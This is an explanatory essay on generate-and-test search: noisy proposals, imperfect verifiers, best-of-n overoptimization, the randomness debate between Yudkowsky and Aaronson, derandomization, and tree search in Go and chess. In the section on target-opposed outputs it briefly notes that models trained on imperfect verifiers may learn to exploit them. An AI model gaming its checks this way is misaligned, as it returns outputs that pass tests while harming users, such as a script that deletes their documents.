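# Sampling candidates and filtering them as a model of noisy goal-directed search

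## What generate-and-test search is, and how noise and filtering interact

Generate-and-test search solves problems in two parts. A generator proposes possible answers, often partly at random, and a check rejects the ones that fail. Programs that play Go, prove theorems or write software can work this way, and natural selection does something similar with living things. Even when the guesses are close to noise, the answer that survives can be exactly right, such as a valid proof or a program that does just what its user wanted.

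Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, pointed out that a child doodling symbols might write cos²x + sin²x = 1 by accident. The equation has 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 signs, there are about 2^73 strings of that length. Ashby estimated that the left and right turns of colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a binary code, produce the equation more than 100,000 times a second. They produce the same equation ending in 2 instead of 1 just as readily, so the output doesn't show which version is true. A mathematician, unlike the child, rejects the wrong versions. Ashby therefore proposed building a problem-solving machine from a random source, which would supply all the possibilities, and a device that selects the answer from its output.

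Generate-and-test search works only where a wrong guess does little harm. *Selection vs Control* (2019), an essay on kinds of optimization, separates processes that can try many options and keep one from processes that get a single run, such as a heat-seeking missile, which cannot undo a bad turn. A search can discard a million bad candidates and lose only time. Some systems combine the two kinds of process. A chess program cannot take back a move on the board, but it chooses each one by examining many moves it never plays.

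### The parts of a search

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) gave the example of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The problem is small enough to work through by hand, either by trying the numbers in order from 51 or by picking at random until one works.

A candidate is one complete output to be checked, here a single number. The target is the set of candidates that meet the searcher's actual goal. In Turing's problem the target has one member, 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. The proposal distribution gives the probability that the generator produces each possible candidate. If someone guesses evenly among the numbers from 51 to 199, each has a probability of 1/149. The verifier accepts, rejects or scores a candidate, here with a little arithmetic. The filter is the verifier together with the rule that decides which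 candidate the search returns.

The two most important selection rules are threshold selection and top-score selection. Threshold selection returns a candidate whose score passes a fixed bar, which in the simplest case is a pass/fail check. Rejection sampling is threshold selection that keeps drawing until a candidate passes. Top-score selection, also called best-of-n, draws n candidates and returns the one with the highest score. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) draws the same distinction between verification, which judges each candidate on its own, and ranking, which compares candidates. When every candidate is bad, threshold selection can return nothing, while top-score selection still returns one of them.

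How noisy the proposals are is often adjustable. Many generators give each option i a score zᵢ and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, in which T is the temperature:

probability of option i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If options A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives them probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at a low temperature of 0.5, and 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6% at a high temperature of 2. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution. Which temperature is better depends on which option is correct. If only C is correct, it takes 63 draws on average to produce it at the low temperature and between five and six at the high one. If A is correct, the extra noise only wastes draws. As the temperature approaches zero, the top option takes all the probability, so a hundred samples would all be the same candidate. Language models write text a fragment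 at a time and apply the formula at every fragment, so a small change in temperature can have a large cumulative effect on a long answer.

### Measuring how small the target is

A search does less selecting when one candidate in four is acceptable than when one in a million is. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed measuring this in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of one over the share of possible outcomes that are at least as preferred as the one achieved. Applied to candidates, this gives selection bits, the base-2 logarithm of how many candidates must be tried, on average, for one to qualify. Turing's puzzle takes about 7.2 bits. Each further bit doubles the expected number of tries. In *Worse Than Random*, a post from two weeks later, Yudkowsky noted that blind guessing can reach 12 bits with 4,096 tries but needs about 10^30 to reach 100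 bits.

The number of bits in a selection depends on the set the searcher is choosing from. In Ashby's example, someone who knows two plumbers and decides to ring one of them makes a one-bit selection, while a secretary who finds the same plumber's number in a directory of 50,000 makes a 15.6-bit selection. Similarly, a generator that already favours good candidates leaves fewer bits for the filter to supply, so the filter's contribution depends on the proposal distribution.

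Let p be the chance that a single candidate is on target. The chance that N candidates in a row all miss is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one hits, called coverage or pass@N, is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

For Turing's puzzle with random guessing, coverage is about 64% after 150 guesses and 97% after 500. As long as p is above zero, coverage approaches 100% as the number of guesses grows, so a noisy generator given enough tries will almost certainly produce the precise answer. The search must also pick that answer out, which is easy in Turing's case because the arithmetic check never accepts a wrong number.

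### What an imperfect verifier does to the result

Most checks are imperfect. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) observes that research on best-of-n has mostly assumed an accurate verifier, although unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) can miss unusual inputs and checkers for math answers often recognize only some of the valid responses. To describe these errors, let t be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and let f, the false positive rate, be the chance that it accepts a wrong one.

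Each draw is then both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. Wrong candidates slip through with probability f(1 − p), so the chance that a draw is accepted at all is s = a + f(1 − p). Now suppose the search stops at the first acceptance. It succeeds on draw k if the first k − 1 draws were all rejected, which has probability (1 − s)^(k − 1), and draw k is both correct and accepted. Adding this up over N draws gives a geometric series, whose sum is

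success after N samples = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the same formula for a search that draws all N candidates first and then picks one of the accepted ones uniformly at random. The proof gives each candidate a random arrival time, which makes this pick equivalent to taking the accepted candidate that arrived first.

The first factor, a/s, is the precision, the share of accepted candidates that are on target, and it does not depend on N. The second factor is the chance that at least one candidate is accepted. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate can approach a/s but not exceed it. With a perfect verifier (t = 1, f = 0), this limit is 100% and the formula reduces to coverage. If the verifier accepts everything, the limit is p, the same as with no filter.

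A verifier might accept every correct candidate and only 1% of wrong ones. If 1% of all candidates are correct, an accepted candidate has about a 50% chance of being correct, however many are sampled. If 0.1% are correct, the chance is about 9%.

| Samples drawn | Coverage, p = 1% | Success, p = 1% | Coverage, p = 0.1% | Success, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
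| 100 | 63.4% | 43.5% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50.3% | 63.2% | 9.1% |

With ten samples, the verifier's flaw has little visible effect. Iyengar proves that, in general, small sampling budgets perform as if the verifier made no false acceptances, while large ones reach the ceiling that false acceptances impose. A team that tests its system on ten samples could therefore overestimate how well it will perform with a thousand.

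Counting draws helps explain the last column. When p is 0.1%, a correct candidate turns up once in 1,000 draws on average, but the verifier accepts one candidate in every 91, so the search usually stops long before it reaches a correct one. Selecting a correct candidate takes about 10 bits of selection, and the filter applied 6.5. The same problem arises in screening for a rare disease. If only one person in a thousand is ill, a test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people will flag mostly healthy people.

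Rearranging a/s shows what matters:

precision = 1 / (1 + (f/t) × (1 − p)/p)

When p is small and t is close to 1, precision is roughly p/(p + f), so noisy search is precise only when f is much smaller than p. For 99% precision, f has to be about a hundredth of p, so if the generator hits the target once in a million draws, the verifier can wrongly accept no more than about one bad candidate in 100 million. With Yudkowsky's 12-bit target and the verifier with a 1% false positive rate, about 2.4% of accepted candidates would be correct.

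Weak verifiers help very little by this measure. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) treats generating and selecting programs as separate problems, and includes artificial verifiers built to reject roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs. If a tenth of the programs were correct and the verifiers accepted all of those, precision under the formula would be 13%, 18% and 31%, respectively.

Rejecting correct candidates is a milder fault, but it can still do harm. If f is zero, a low t only makes the search slower, as Stroebl and colleagues point out for proof checkers. If f is above zero, the ceiling depends on the ratio f/t. In the example with p and f both at 1%, rejecting half of the correct candidates would lower the ceiling from 50% to 34%.

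Experiments also show this ceiling. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 12 language models check one another's answers and their own, for 144 solver-verifier pairs. The solver kept answering until the verifier accepted an answer or the solver had made ten attempts. Theory predicts that the solver's accuracy will approach the verifier's precision as the number of attempts grows. The measured gains in accuracy followed this prediction, and did so more closely with ten attempts than with three, as expected because the limit holds only after many draws.

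All of this assumes that the candidates for a given problem are independent, so one wrong answer doesn't change the chance that the next is wrong or is accepted. But real generators produce duplicate and near-duplicate answers. Iyengar leaves these out of the model and warns that they may bias its forecasts, especially when N is large.

Using an average p for a whole set of problems can also give the wrong coverage. Iyengar's example is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on 128 competition mathematics problems. The model's average solve rate was 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. The formula has to be applied to each problem separately and the results then averaged.

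### Outputs that defeat the goal

So far every wrong candidate has counted the same. Suppose someone wants a script that frees disk space by deleting temporary files, and the verifier measures free space after a trial run on a copy of the disk. One candidate in 100 is on target and deletes only the temporary files. One in 10,000 also deletes the owner's documents. The rest free no space and are harmless misses. The script that deletes the documents is a target-opposed output because it defeats the purpose the verifier is meant to serve, yet it passes the check because deleting the documents frees space.

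With threshold selection, any threshold low enough to admit the good scripts also admits the destructive one. Precision is still high, at about 99%, because f is only about a hundredth of p, but about one in a hundred returned scripts deletes someone's documents.

Top-score selection eventually does worse as it samples more candidates, because the destructive script frees the most space and is selected whenever it appears. The search returns a good script 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 94% with 500. With 10,000, the figure falls to 37%, and in nearly all the remaining cases the search returns the destructive script. This is overoptimization, where selecting too hard on an imperfect score raises the score but lowers true quality. Iyengar proves that, in general, as the number of candidates grows, the success rate of top-score selection approaches the precision among the very highest-scoring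 candidates, which can be higher or lower than the precision among all accepted ones.

The false positive rate hides the danger because it averages over all wrong candidates, nearly all of which are harmless misses. Target-opposed outputs need two separate rates: h, the chance that the generator produces one, and g, the chance that the verifier then accepts it. They make up hg/s of what threshold selection returns. In the disk example, g is 100%, while the verifier accepts none of the harmless misses. h may not stay small, either. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses.

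The harm these outputs can do is the other reason to treat them separately. Stroebl and colleagues assign a value of 1 to a correct answer, zero to no answer, and a penalty to an accepted wrong answer. A threshold search is then worth running only if the odds that an accepted candidate is correct exceed the penalty for a wrong one. In the disk example, those odds are 100 to 1. If losing the documents is more than 100 times as bad as a successful clean-up is good, the owner is better off not running the search, despite its 99% precision.

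For any search of this kind, by a program or a person, we can therefore ask when its noisy proposals hit the target precisely, and whether an imperfect check lets through outputs that miss the goal or defeat it.

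## Guessing a combination lock: does randomness do any of the work?

Yudkowsky's *Worse Than Random* centers on a pushbutton lock that takes four numbers in order, each from a set of 20, giving 20⁴, or 160,000, possible combinations. The searcher starts with no idea which one is right, so the proposals are blind, but the check is exact because the lock opens for only one combination. The way of guessing therefore affects only how long the search takes, not whether a wrong candidate gets through.

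Three searchers try to open a lock with 160,000 equally likely combinations. A repeater enters 0-0-0-0 every time. A random guesser enters a fresh random combination each time and remembers nothing. An enumerator works through 0-0-0-0, 0-0-0-1, 0-0-0-2 and so on. The repeater opens the lock on the first try or never. The random guesser has a 1 in 160,000 chance on each try, whatever came before, so it needs 160,000 tries on average (about 17.3 selection bits). The enumerator needs about 80,000, because the right combination is on average halfway through the order.

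| Searcher | Average tries | Still locked out after 160,000 tries | Still locked out after 1,000,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeater | no finite average | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| Random guesser | 160,000 | 36.8% | 0.2% |
| Enumerator | about 80,000 | 0% | 0% |

Yudkowsky attributes the random guesser's large advantage over the repeater to knowledge, not randomness. Once 0-0-0-0 has failed, the searcher knows that it is wrong and that each of the other 159,999 combinations has become slightly more likely. The repeater and the random guesser both ignore this, but the random guesser rarely enters the same combination twice in a row. Only the enumerator makes full use of this knowledge. If the combination changed every second, a failure would provide no useful information about the next try, and repeating 0-0-0-0 would work as well as guessing at random. The random guesser's advantage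 therefore depends on the combination staying the same.

Yudkowsky's general thesis is that adding randomness improves a method only if one of its steps was doing worse than random. Someone who knows which step that is can usually use that knowledge to design a nonrandom method that does even better.

A systematic search can do worse than random guessing. Some dial locks open if each number is within 2 of the right one. Suppose such a lock has 50 numbers on its dial and a three-number combination. Each guess then covers 125 of the 125,000 combinations, so a random guesser needs 1,000 tries on average. Counting up from 0-0-0 one step at a time takes about 53,000, because nearly every guess covers mostly the same combinations as the one before. Counting in fives covers every combination exactly once in 1,000 guesses, and takes about 500 on average. Random guessing therefore avoids most of the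 wasted guesses of counting by ones, but choosing guesses to fit the tolerance takes half as many tries.

### Hill-climbing and random restarts

The pushbutton lock gives no hint when a guess is nearly right. If it clicked whenever one of the four numbers was correct, a searcher could find them one at a time, in at most 80 tries. Hill-climbing relies on this kind of feedback. It starts from one candidate, tries close variants and moves to one that scores better, which works only if good candidates tend to have good neighbours.

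Many hill-climbing programs pick among the neighbours at random, but this isn't necessarily evidence that noise is useful. Yudkowsky separates the knowledge in such a program from the ignorance left over. The knowledge lies in searching only near the current candidate, which narrows the options enormously. In his example, four neighbours have scores of 60, 55, 52 and 40, and a programmer's formula gives them selection probabilities of 80%, 10%, 9% and 1%. If the program performs badly, the programmer changes the formula rather than looking for a better source of random numbers.

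A climber can also get stuck on a local peak, a candidate that beats all its neighbours but is far from the best. Random-restart hill-climbing deals with this by starting again somewhere random and keeping the best peak found. If one start in 100 leads to the highest peak, a thousand restarts will find it with a probability of over 99.99%. On Yudkowsky's account, a stuck climber that keeps searching the same neighbours is much like the repeater, so almost any change is an improvement. But he offers no better nonrandom rule for choosing the next start, and a searcher who knows nothing about where the peaks are has no obvious way to find such a rule.

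### The averaging argument

A short proof supports Yudkowsky's thesis when the problems come from a fixed distribution. In a follow-up post, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), he credits a compact version to a commenter called Nominull. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, his main critic in the comments, accepts the proof.

A randomized search could toss all its coins before it starts. Call the results r. Once r is settled, the search is deterministic, so a randomized search is a mixture of deterministic ones, each with some probability q(r). Let μ(x) be the probability of facing problem x, and let c(r, x) be the number of tries that search r needs to solve it. The average cost of search r is

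C(r) = Σₓ μ(x) c(r, x)

and the average cost of the mixture is

Σᵣ q(r) C(r)

A weighted average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it. So at least one r has a cost C(r) no higher than the mixture's. Using that r every time gives a deterministic search that does at least as well as the randomized one.

The random guesser is a mixture of all possible sequences of guesses. Any sequence that tries every combination once before repeating one takes about 80,000 tries on average. The others take longer, so the random guesser averages 160,000. All the orders without repeats are equally good, so shuffling the enumerator's list doesn't change its average.

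The proof shows that a good deterministic search exists but not how to find it, as another commenter pointed out. It also assumes that the problem does not depend on the searcher's method. Yudkowsky and Aaronson disagree mostly about what to do when that assumption fails, or when nobody knows μ.

### Opponents and unknown inputs

If the lock's owner knows the order in which the enumerator tries combinations, the owner can make every search take 160,000 tries by setting the lock to the last combination on the list. If the enumerator shuffles the list in private, the average falls back to about 80,000 whichever combination the owner picks.

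Aaronson's example has a much larger gap. In a string of n bits, exactly a quarter are 1s, all in the same half, and the task is to find out which half. A deterministic method may have to read n/4 + 1 bits, because an opponent who knows its reading order can put 0s in the first n/4 places it looks. A method that reads random positions has a 1 in 4 chance of finding a 1 each time, so it needs four readings on average, whatever the string. With a million bits, the deterministic method may need 250,001 readings, while the chance that the random method needs more than 100 is about 3 in 10 trillion.

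One commenter, Don Geddis, objected that this compares one method's average with the other's worst case. But Aaronson uses the worst possible string for both methods and averages only over the random method's choices. The objection has some force, because if the strings were random, a fixed order that alternated between the two halves would do just as well. Reading at random does better only if the string might be a bad match for the fixed order.

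Yudkowsky agrees that randomness helps against an opponent who can predict the searcher. In rock-paper-scissors against a cleverer player, choosing at random is the best defence, though it wins only a third of the time. Yudkowsky argues that randomness adds no intelligence to the player's choices and helps only because it makes the opponent's intelligence useless.

He finds a hidden opponent in the weighted majority algorithm, which gives his post its title. The algorithm combines yes-or-no predictions from n experts. It gives the answer with more total weight behind it, then halves the weight of every expert who was wrong. If the best expert makes m mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes. A randomized version, which picks each answer with a probability proportional to its weight, makes at most 1.39m + 2 ln n mistakes on average. For 16 experts, the best of whom makes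 10 mistakes, the limits are about 34 and 19.

The first limit allows for an environment that puts slightly more than half of the weight on the wrong side every time the algorithm errs. The randomized version would be right about half the time in those cases, but its better limit would no longer hold if the environment had a copy of the random numbers. Yudkowsky concludes that the improvement comes from assuming that an opponent can predict everything except the random choices. He predicted that the unrandomized version would do better on ordinary problems, and a commenter who simulated independent experts found that it did.

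Aaronson replied that theorists plan for the worst case because they do not know which inputs will turn up, not because they think the world is hostile. Programmers are often in this situation. Someone who writes a sorting routine for a software library cannot know what lists it will have to sort, because it will be used by programs that do not exist yet.

Sorting also shows that bad inputs can be common even when no opponent chooses them. Quicksort picks one item from a list, divides the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeats the process on each part. If it always picks the first item, its worst case is a list already in order, which real programs often produce. Sorting such a list of a million items takes about 500 billion comparisons, whereas picking at random takes roughly 25 million on average. A programmer who knows about sorted lists can pick the middle item instead, as Yudkowsky's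 principle would suggest. But a commenter noted that the lists that defeat this rule also come up more often than chance would predict.

Yudkowsky makes an exception when using everything a searcher knows would take more computation than it saves. A pseudo-random method that takes little computation is then the sensible choice. He still expected that any environment too regular to treat as random would usually have enough structure to be worth exploiting, though he said this came from his theory and not from experience. Aaronson also likes to remove randomness from algorithms, but described it as hard work that does not always succeed.

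The averaging argument shows that Yudkowsky is right when the distribution is known, but when it is unknown, the practical case for randomness looks stronger than his posts suggest. For example, a programmer writing quicksort can get a guarantee for every list by picking pivots at random, without working out what the lists will look like.

### Can randomness always be removed?

Computer scientists ask a precise version of this question, which is whether P equals BPP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the corresponding class for programs that can toss coins and are right with probability at least 2/3 on every input. The exact figure matters little, because running such a program 500 times and taking the majority answer cuts the chance of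 error below one in a trillion.

If P equals BPP, randomness never turns an infeasible problem of this kind into a feasible one, although it could still make programs faster. Most experts believe the two are equal, but this hasn't been proved.

The main approach to proving that P equals BPP replaces random sampling with enumeration. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that fast programs cannot tell apart from coin tosses. A 20-bit seed has only about a million possible values, so a program could try them all and take the majority answer. This stays practical if the seed's length grows only logarithmically with the input's. Generators good enough for this exist if certain problems are as hard as they seem. Goldreich's *In a World of P=BPP* proves that this approach is in a sense the only one, since P can equal BPP only if suitable generators exist.

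Goldreich also extends the result from yes-or-no problems to search. If P equals BPP, a deterministic program can solve in polynomial time any search problem that a randomized one can, provided that candidates can be checked efficiently. Without that condition, randomness can be necessary. Goldreich's example starts with a numbered list of all deterministic programs. Given an input of length n, the task is to find a string of n bits that differs from the output of every program numbered below n. Those programs exclude fewer than n of the 2ⁿ possible strings, so for long inputs a random string almost certainly qualifies. But every deterministic program is on the list, so it fails on all inputs longer than its number. The task rules out each program's output, much as a lock owner who knows the enumerator's order can avoid the combinations it tries first.

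Researchers removed randomness from several well-known problems in 2026:

- **Matching:** Five researchers found a fast parallel method for pairing up two groups of people when only some pairs are acceptable. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes this as a central problem that had been open since the 1980s.
- **Small memory:** OpenAI proved that coin tosses add nothing to what programs can solve when their memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) notes that the proof also has a computer-checkable version.
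- **Networks:** Khanna, Putterman and Song published a deterministic method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects a network, in time proportional to the network's size. Only a randomized method had been that fast before. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the problem had been open for decades, and the three researchers say that AI generated the main ideas.

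These results support Yudkowsky's view that a nonrandom method is often there to find. They also show how much work finding it can take.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety group, has pursued a related idea since 2025. ARC's *Competing with sampling* cites Yudkowsky's post and proposes that an estimate based on a neural network's structure should be able to match one based on random samples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for simple networks with random weights, and in some cases beat sampling by a factor of over 100. This work is about estimating an average over many inputs, whereas search needs only one good candidate. ARC explained in 2026 that its methods may still choose at random which cases to examine, but may not assume that the remaining cases are similar.

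### Randomness, pseudo-randomness and variety

Search needs candidates that differ from one another, and the enumerator produces them without any randomness. Pseudo-random numbers come from a deterministic formula and a seed. They look patternless, but anyone who has the formula and the seed can reproduce them. True randomness, for example from a quantum measurement, is unpredictable even to someone who knows everything about the method.

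Pseudo-random numbers are an easy source of variety for a searcher who doesn't know a good order, because any patterns in them are unlikely to match those of the problem. Yudkowsky notes that a decent pseudo-random generator works as well for optimization as thermal noise does. A poor one can do harm, and Aaronson pointed out that flawed generators have caused strange errors in simulations. The searcher needs true randomness, or at least a secret seed, only if an opponent could exploit knowing the next move.

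Variety among searchers also matters. Suppose ten people, each with an identical copy of the lock, are looking for the same combination and cannot communicate. If they all count up from 0-0-0-0, they take as long as one person would, about 80,000 rounds on average. If they all guess at random, they need about 16,000. If they could divide up the list beforehand, they would need about 8,000. A commenter on *Worse Than Random* described a similar case where randomness seems unavoidable. Another replied that each searcher could calculate a starting point from something unique, such as an ID number. Random guessing and unique starting points both work by making the searchers start in different places.

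## Tree search in Go and chess: from random playouts to learned move proposals

Nearly all the difficulty in choosing a move in Go or chess lies in checking whether the move is good. A player can easily list every legal move but may have to play on for a hundred moves to learn whether one of them was good, whereas someone guessing a lock's combination knows at once whether a guess was right. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves and an empty Go board offers 361, so picking the single best move takes only about 5 selection bits in chess and 8.5 in Go.

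Here a candidate is a legal move in the current position, and the target is the set of moves that keep the best result the player can force. Programs look for these moves in a game tree, which starts from the current position (the root) and branches with every legal move, every reply and so on. The whole tree is far too big to search. For decades, chess programs searched part of it and scored the positions at its edge with a formula for things like material and king safety. They assumed that each side would pick the move that scored best for it, a rule called minimax. This approach worked badly in Go because nobody had an accurate formula for scoring a position. Coulom explained in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) that most Go positions are still in flux, so a search rarely reaches a quiet position where it can stop and score.

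### Random playouts

One way to score a position without a formula is to finish the game many times with random moves and average the results. Coulom combined these playouts with a growing tree, a method that programmers now call Monte Carlo tree search. It repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. **Select:** Starting at the root, follow moves down the tree built so far, favouring those with good results.
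2. **Expand:** At the edge of the tree, add a new position.
3. **Evaluate:** Play random moves from there to the end of the game, and score the final position by the rules.
4. **Back up:** Add the result to the running average of every move on the path from the root.

Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (2006), gave the selection step a precise rule, called UCT. In each position, the search follows the move with the highest value of

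average result + C × √(ln t / s)

where t is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, s is the number that tried this move, and C is a constant. After 1,000 simulations, the square root is 0.83 for a move tried 10 times and 0.12 for one tried 500 times. Neglected moves therefore get another chance, in case their early results were misleading.

This rule involves no randomness. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, did pick moves inside the tree at random, with probabilities based on their results so far, but it picked from the list of legal moves. The noise was in the playouts, which were used to estimate how good a move was rather than to propose new ones.

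When a program picks the move with the highest noisy estimate, that estimate tends to be too high. Suppose 20 moves would each win exactly half of all random playouts, and the program tries each one ten times. On average, the best-looking move will win about 79% of its playouts. Coulom measured this effect in 1,500 positions on a 9×9 board, which has 81 points. After 128 simulations, scoring a position by its best-looking move overestimated its value by an average of 37 points compared with a longer search, while averaging all the simulations underestimated it by about three. With 262,144 simulations, the best-looking move's score was slightly more accurate than the average, so Crazy Stone shifted gradually from the average towards the maximum as results accumulated.

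Running more playouts reduces random error but doesn't remove bias. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's page on *UCT*, random playouts can favour a losing move if only one or a few of the opponent's replies refute it. Suppose the opponent has 20 replies to move A, one that wins for the opponent and 19 that lose, while move B gives the program a 60% chance of winning. Random playouts score A at 95%, however many the program runs. A is a target-opposed output because it lets the opponent win, yet it passes the check with a higher score than B.

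The tree corrects this mistake by recording results separately for each of the opponent's replies and more often selecting the replies that work for the opponent. Once four in five simulations through A go to the refutation, A's average falls to 20%, well below B's. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for games of limited length, UCT's chance of choosing a wrong move at the root approaches zero as simulations accumulate. In their tests on artificial games, UCT found the right move after examining about as many positions as alpha-beta, the standard efficient form of minimax. Playouts without selective search levelled off at a significant error rate.

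That guarantee may take a very long time to matter. Crazy Stone won 25% of its games against the conventional program GNU Go with four minutes per game, and 36% with 16 minutes. Coulom found that most of its losses involved tactics too deep for it to find, such as ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones across the board. Random play almost never follows such a sequence. If each of ten turns has one right move out of 50, a random playout chooses all ten right moves about once in 10^17 attempts.

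### Learned proposals and learned values

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 using neural networks and playouts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no playouts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained a single network that takes a position and produces two outputs. The first is a prior, a probability for each move, which serves as the proposal distribution. The second is a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win), which replaces the playouts.

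The four steps remain, but evaluating a new position now means running the network once. The selection step follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions reached through move a, P(a) is the move's prior, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant that controls exploration. The search may choose a move because its results so far are good, its prior is high or it has rarely been tried.

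Suppose the search has made 100 visits to three moves, and c is 1:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The next simulation goes to C, which has the worst average but a large bonus because the search has tried it only once. If the position it reaches is worth +0.50 to the player, C's average rises to 0.20 and its total to 0.53, so C gets the following simulation too. If the position is worth −0.70, C's average drops to −0.40 and the search returns to A. Deeper in the tree, values change sign at each level, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

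When the search ends, the program plays the most-visited move. This is top-score selection, with visit count as the score. Visit count is safer than average value because a few lucky results can give a move a high average, but a move gets many visits only if its results stay good as the search returns to it. Coulom had used a similar rule for the same reason.

The prior lets the search skip most of the tree. Kocsis and Szepesvári noted that if a program can rule out half the options at every turn, searching D moves ahead takes (1/2)^D of the work. For 20 moves, that is about a millionth. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, a version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero examined 60,000 chess positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, a leading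 conventional program, but it won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost six, with the rest drawn.

### Noise in training, but hardly any in matches

In matches, AlphaGo Zero's search is nearly deterministic, but it randomly rotates or reflects the board before evaluating a position. The rules of Go are the same in every orientation, so this averages out some of the network's biases. AlphaZero skips this step because chess lacks the same symmetry. In one set of games against Stockfish, AlphaZero's developers slightly randomized its opening moves, which kept the programs from repeating games, but AlphaZero lost more often.

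Both programs learned by playing against themselves. Training moved the network's priors towards the search's visit counts and its values towards the results of the games. A deterministic player would repeat the same game until its network changed, so AlphaGo Zero added noise in two places during training.

For the first 30 moves of each game, the program chose each move with probability proportional to its visit count. If three moves had 800, 600 and 200 of the 1,600 visits, it played them 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the time. This corresponds to a temperature T of 1 in a formula that raises each visit count to the power 1/T. From move 31, T was close to zero, so the program played the most-visited move. The randomness in the opening produced varied positions, and the later moves were as strong as the search could make them.

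The program also replaced each prior p at the root with 0.75p + 0.25η. The η values are random shares that add up to 1, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with α = 0.03. A small α gives most of the noise to a few moves. If a move with a prior of 0.1% receives half the noise, its prior rises to about 12.6%, and the search will examine it more closely. If the move is bad, its value will be low and the search will soon abandon it. Without this noise, a good move with a mistakenly low prior might get few visits, and training on those visit counts would reinforce the low prior.

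The right amount of noise depends on the game. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) set α to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, in inverse proportion to the typical number of legal moves. *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias* compared several settings on Connect 4 and found that a good choice of α improved AlphaZero's play considerably.

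Noise in training doesn't always help, though. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes a chess network that plays without search. Rewarding the network for keeping its move probabilities spread out raised its puzzle accuracy by about one percentage point, to 94.9%, but did not measurably change its playing strength.

### Strength with and without search

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay on AI, names the two sources of these programs' strength. Direct optimization works out an answer for the situation at hand, as tree search does. Amortized optimization learns a mapping from situations to answers in advance, so each later use takes little computation. AlphaGo combines the two, and removing the search shows how much the network can do alone.

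Researchers measure playing strength in Elo points, on a scale where a lead of 200 means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its highest-probability move without search. With search, at five seconds per move, the rating was 5,185. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network alone was still almost as strong as the AlphaGo version that used search to beat the European champion in 2015 (3,144).

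*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) makes similar comparisons in chess, including for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) also reports a large gain from search, of almost 1,600 points for a network trained on limited hardware, although the last tenfold increase in search added only 137. *CHSM8* (2026) gives figures for another recent program, ChessLFM, whose search takes about 30 times as long per move as its network alone.

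| Program | Network alone | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go), 5 seconds per move | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess), 400 simulations | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| Limited-hardware chess network, 100,000 searches | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 |
| ChessLFM | 1,687 | 2,001 | 314 |

Ratings from different studies are on different scales, so only the gains within each row are meaningful, and even those depend on how much search the program did.

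A player can filter candidate moves without tree search. The AlphaZero and Leela figures in the table come from the prior alone, but Ruoss and colleagues also tested players that used the value network to score the position after each legal move and then chose the best move. This is top-score selection over a complete list of candidates. It added 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela, roughly a third and a fifth of the gain from 400 simulations.

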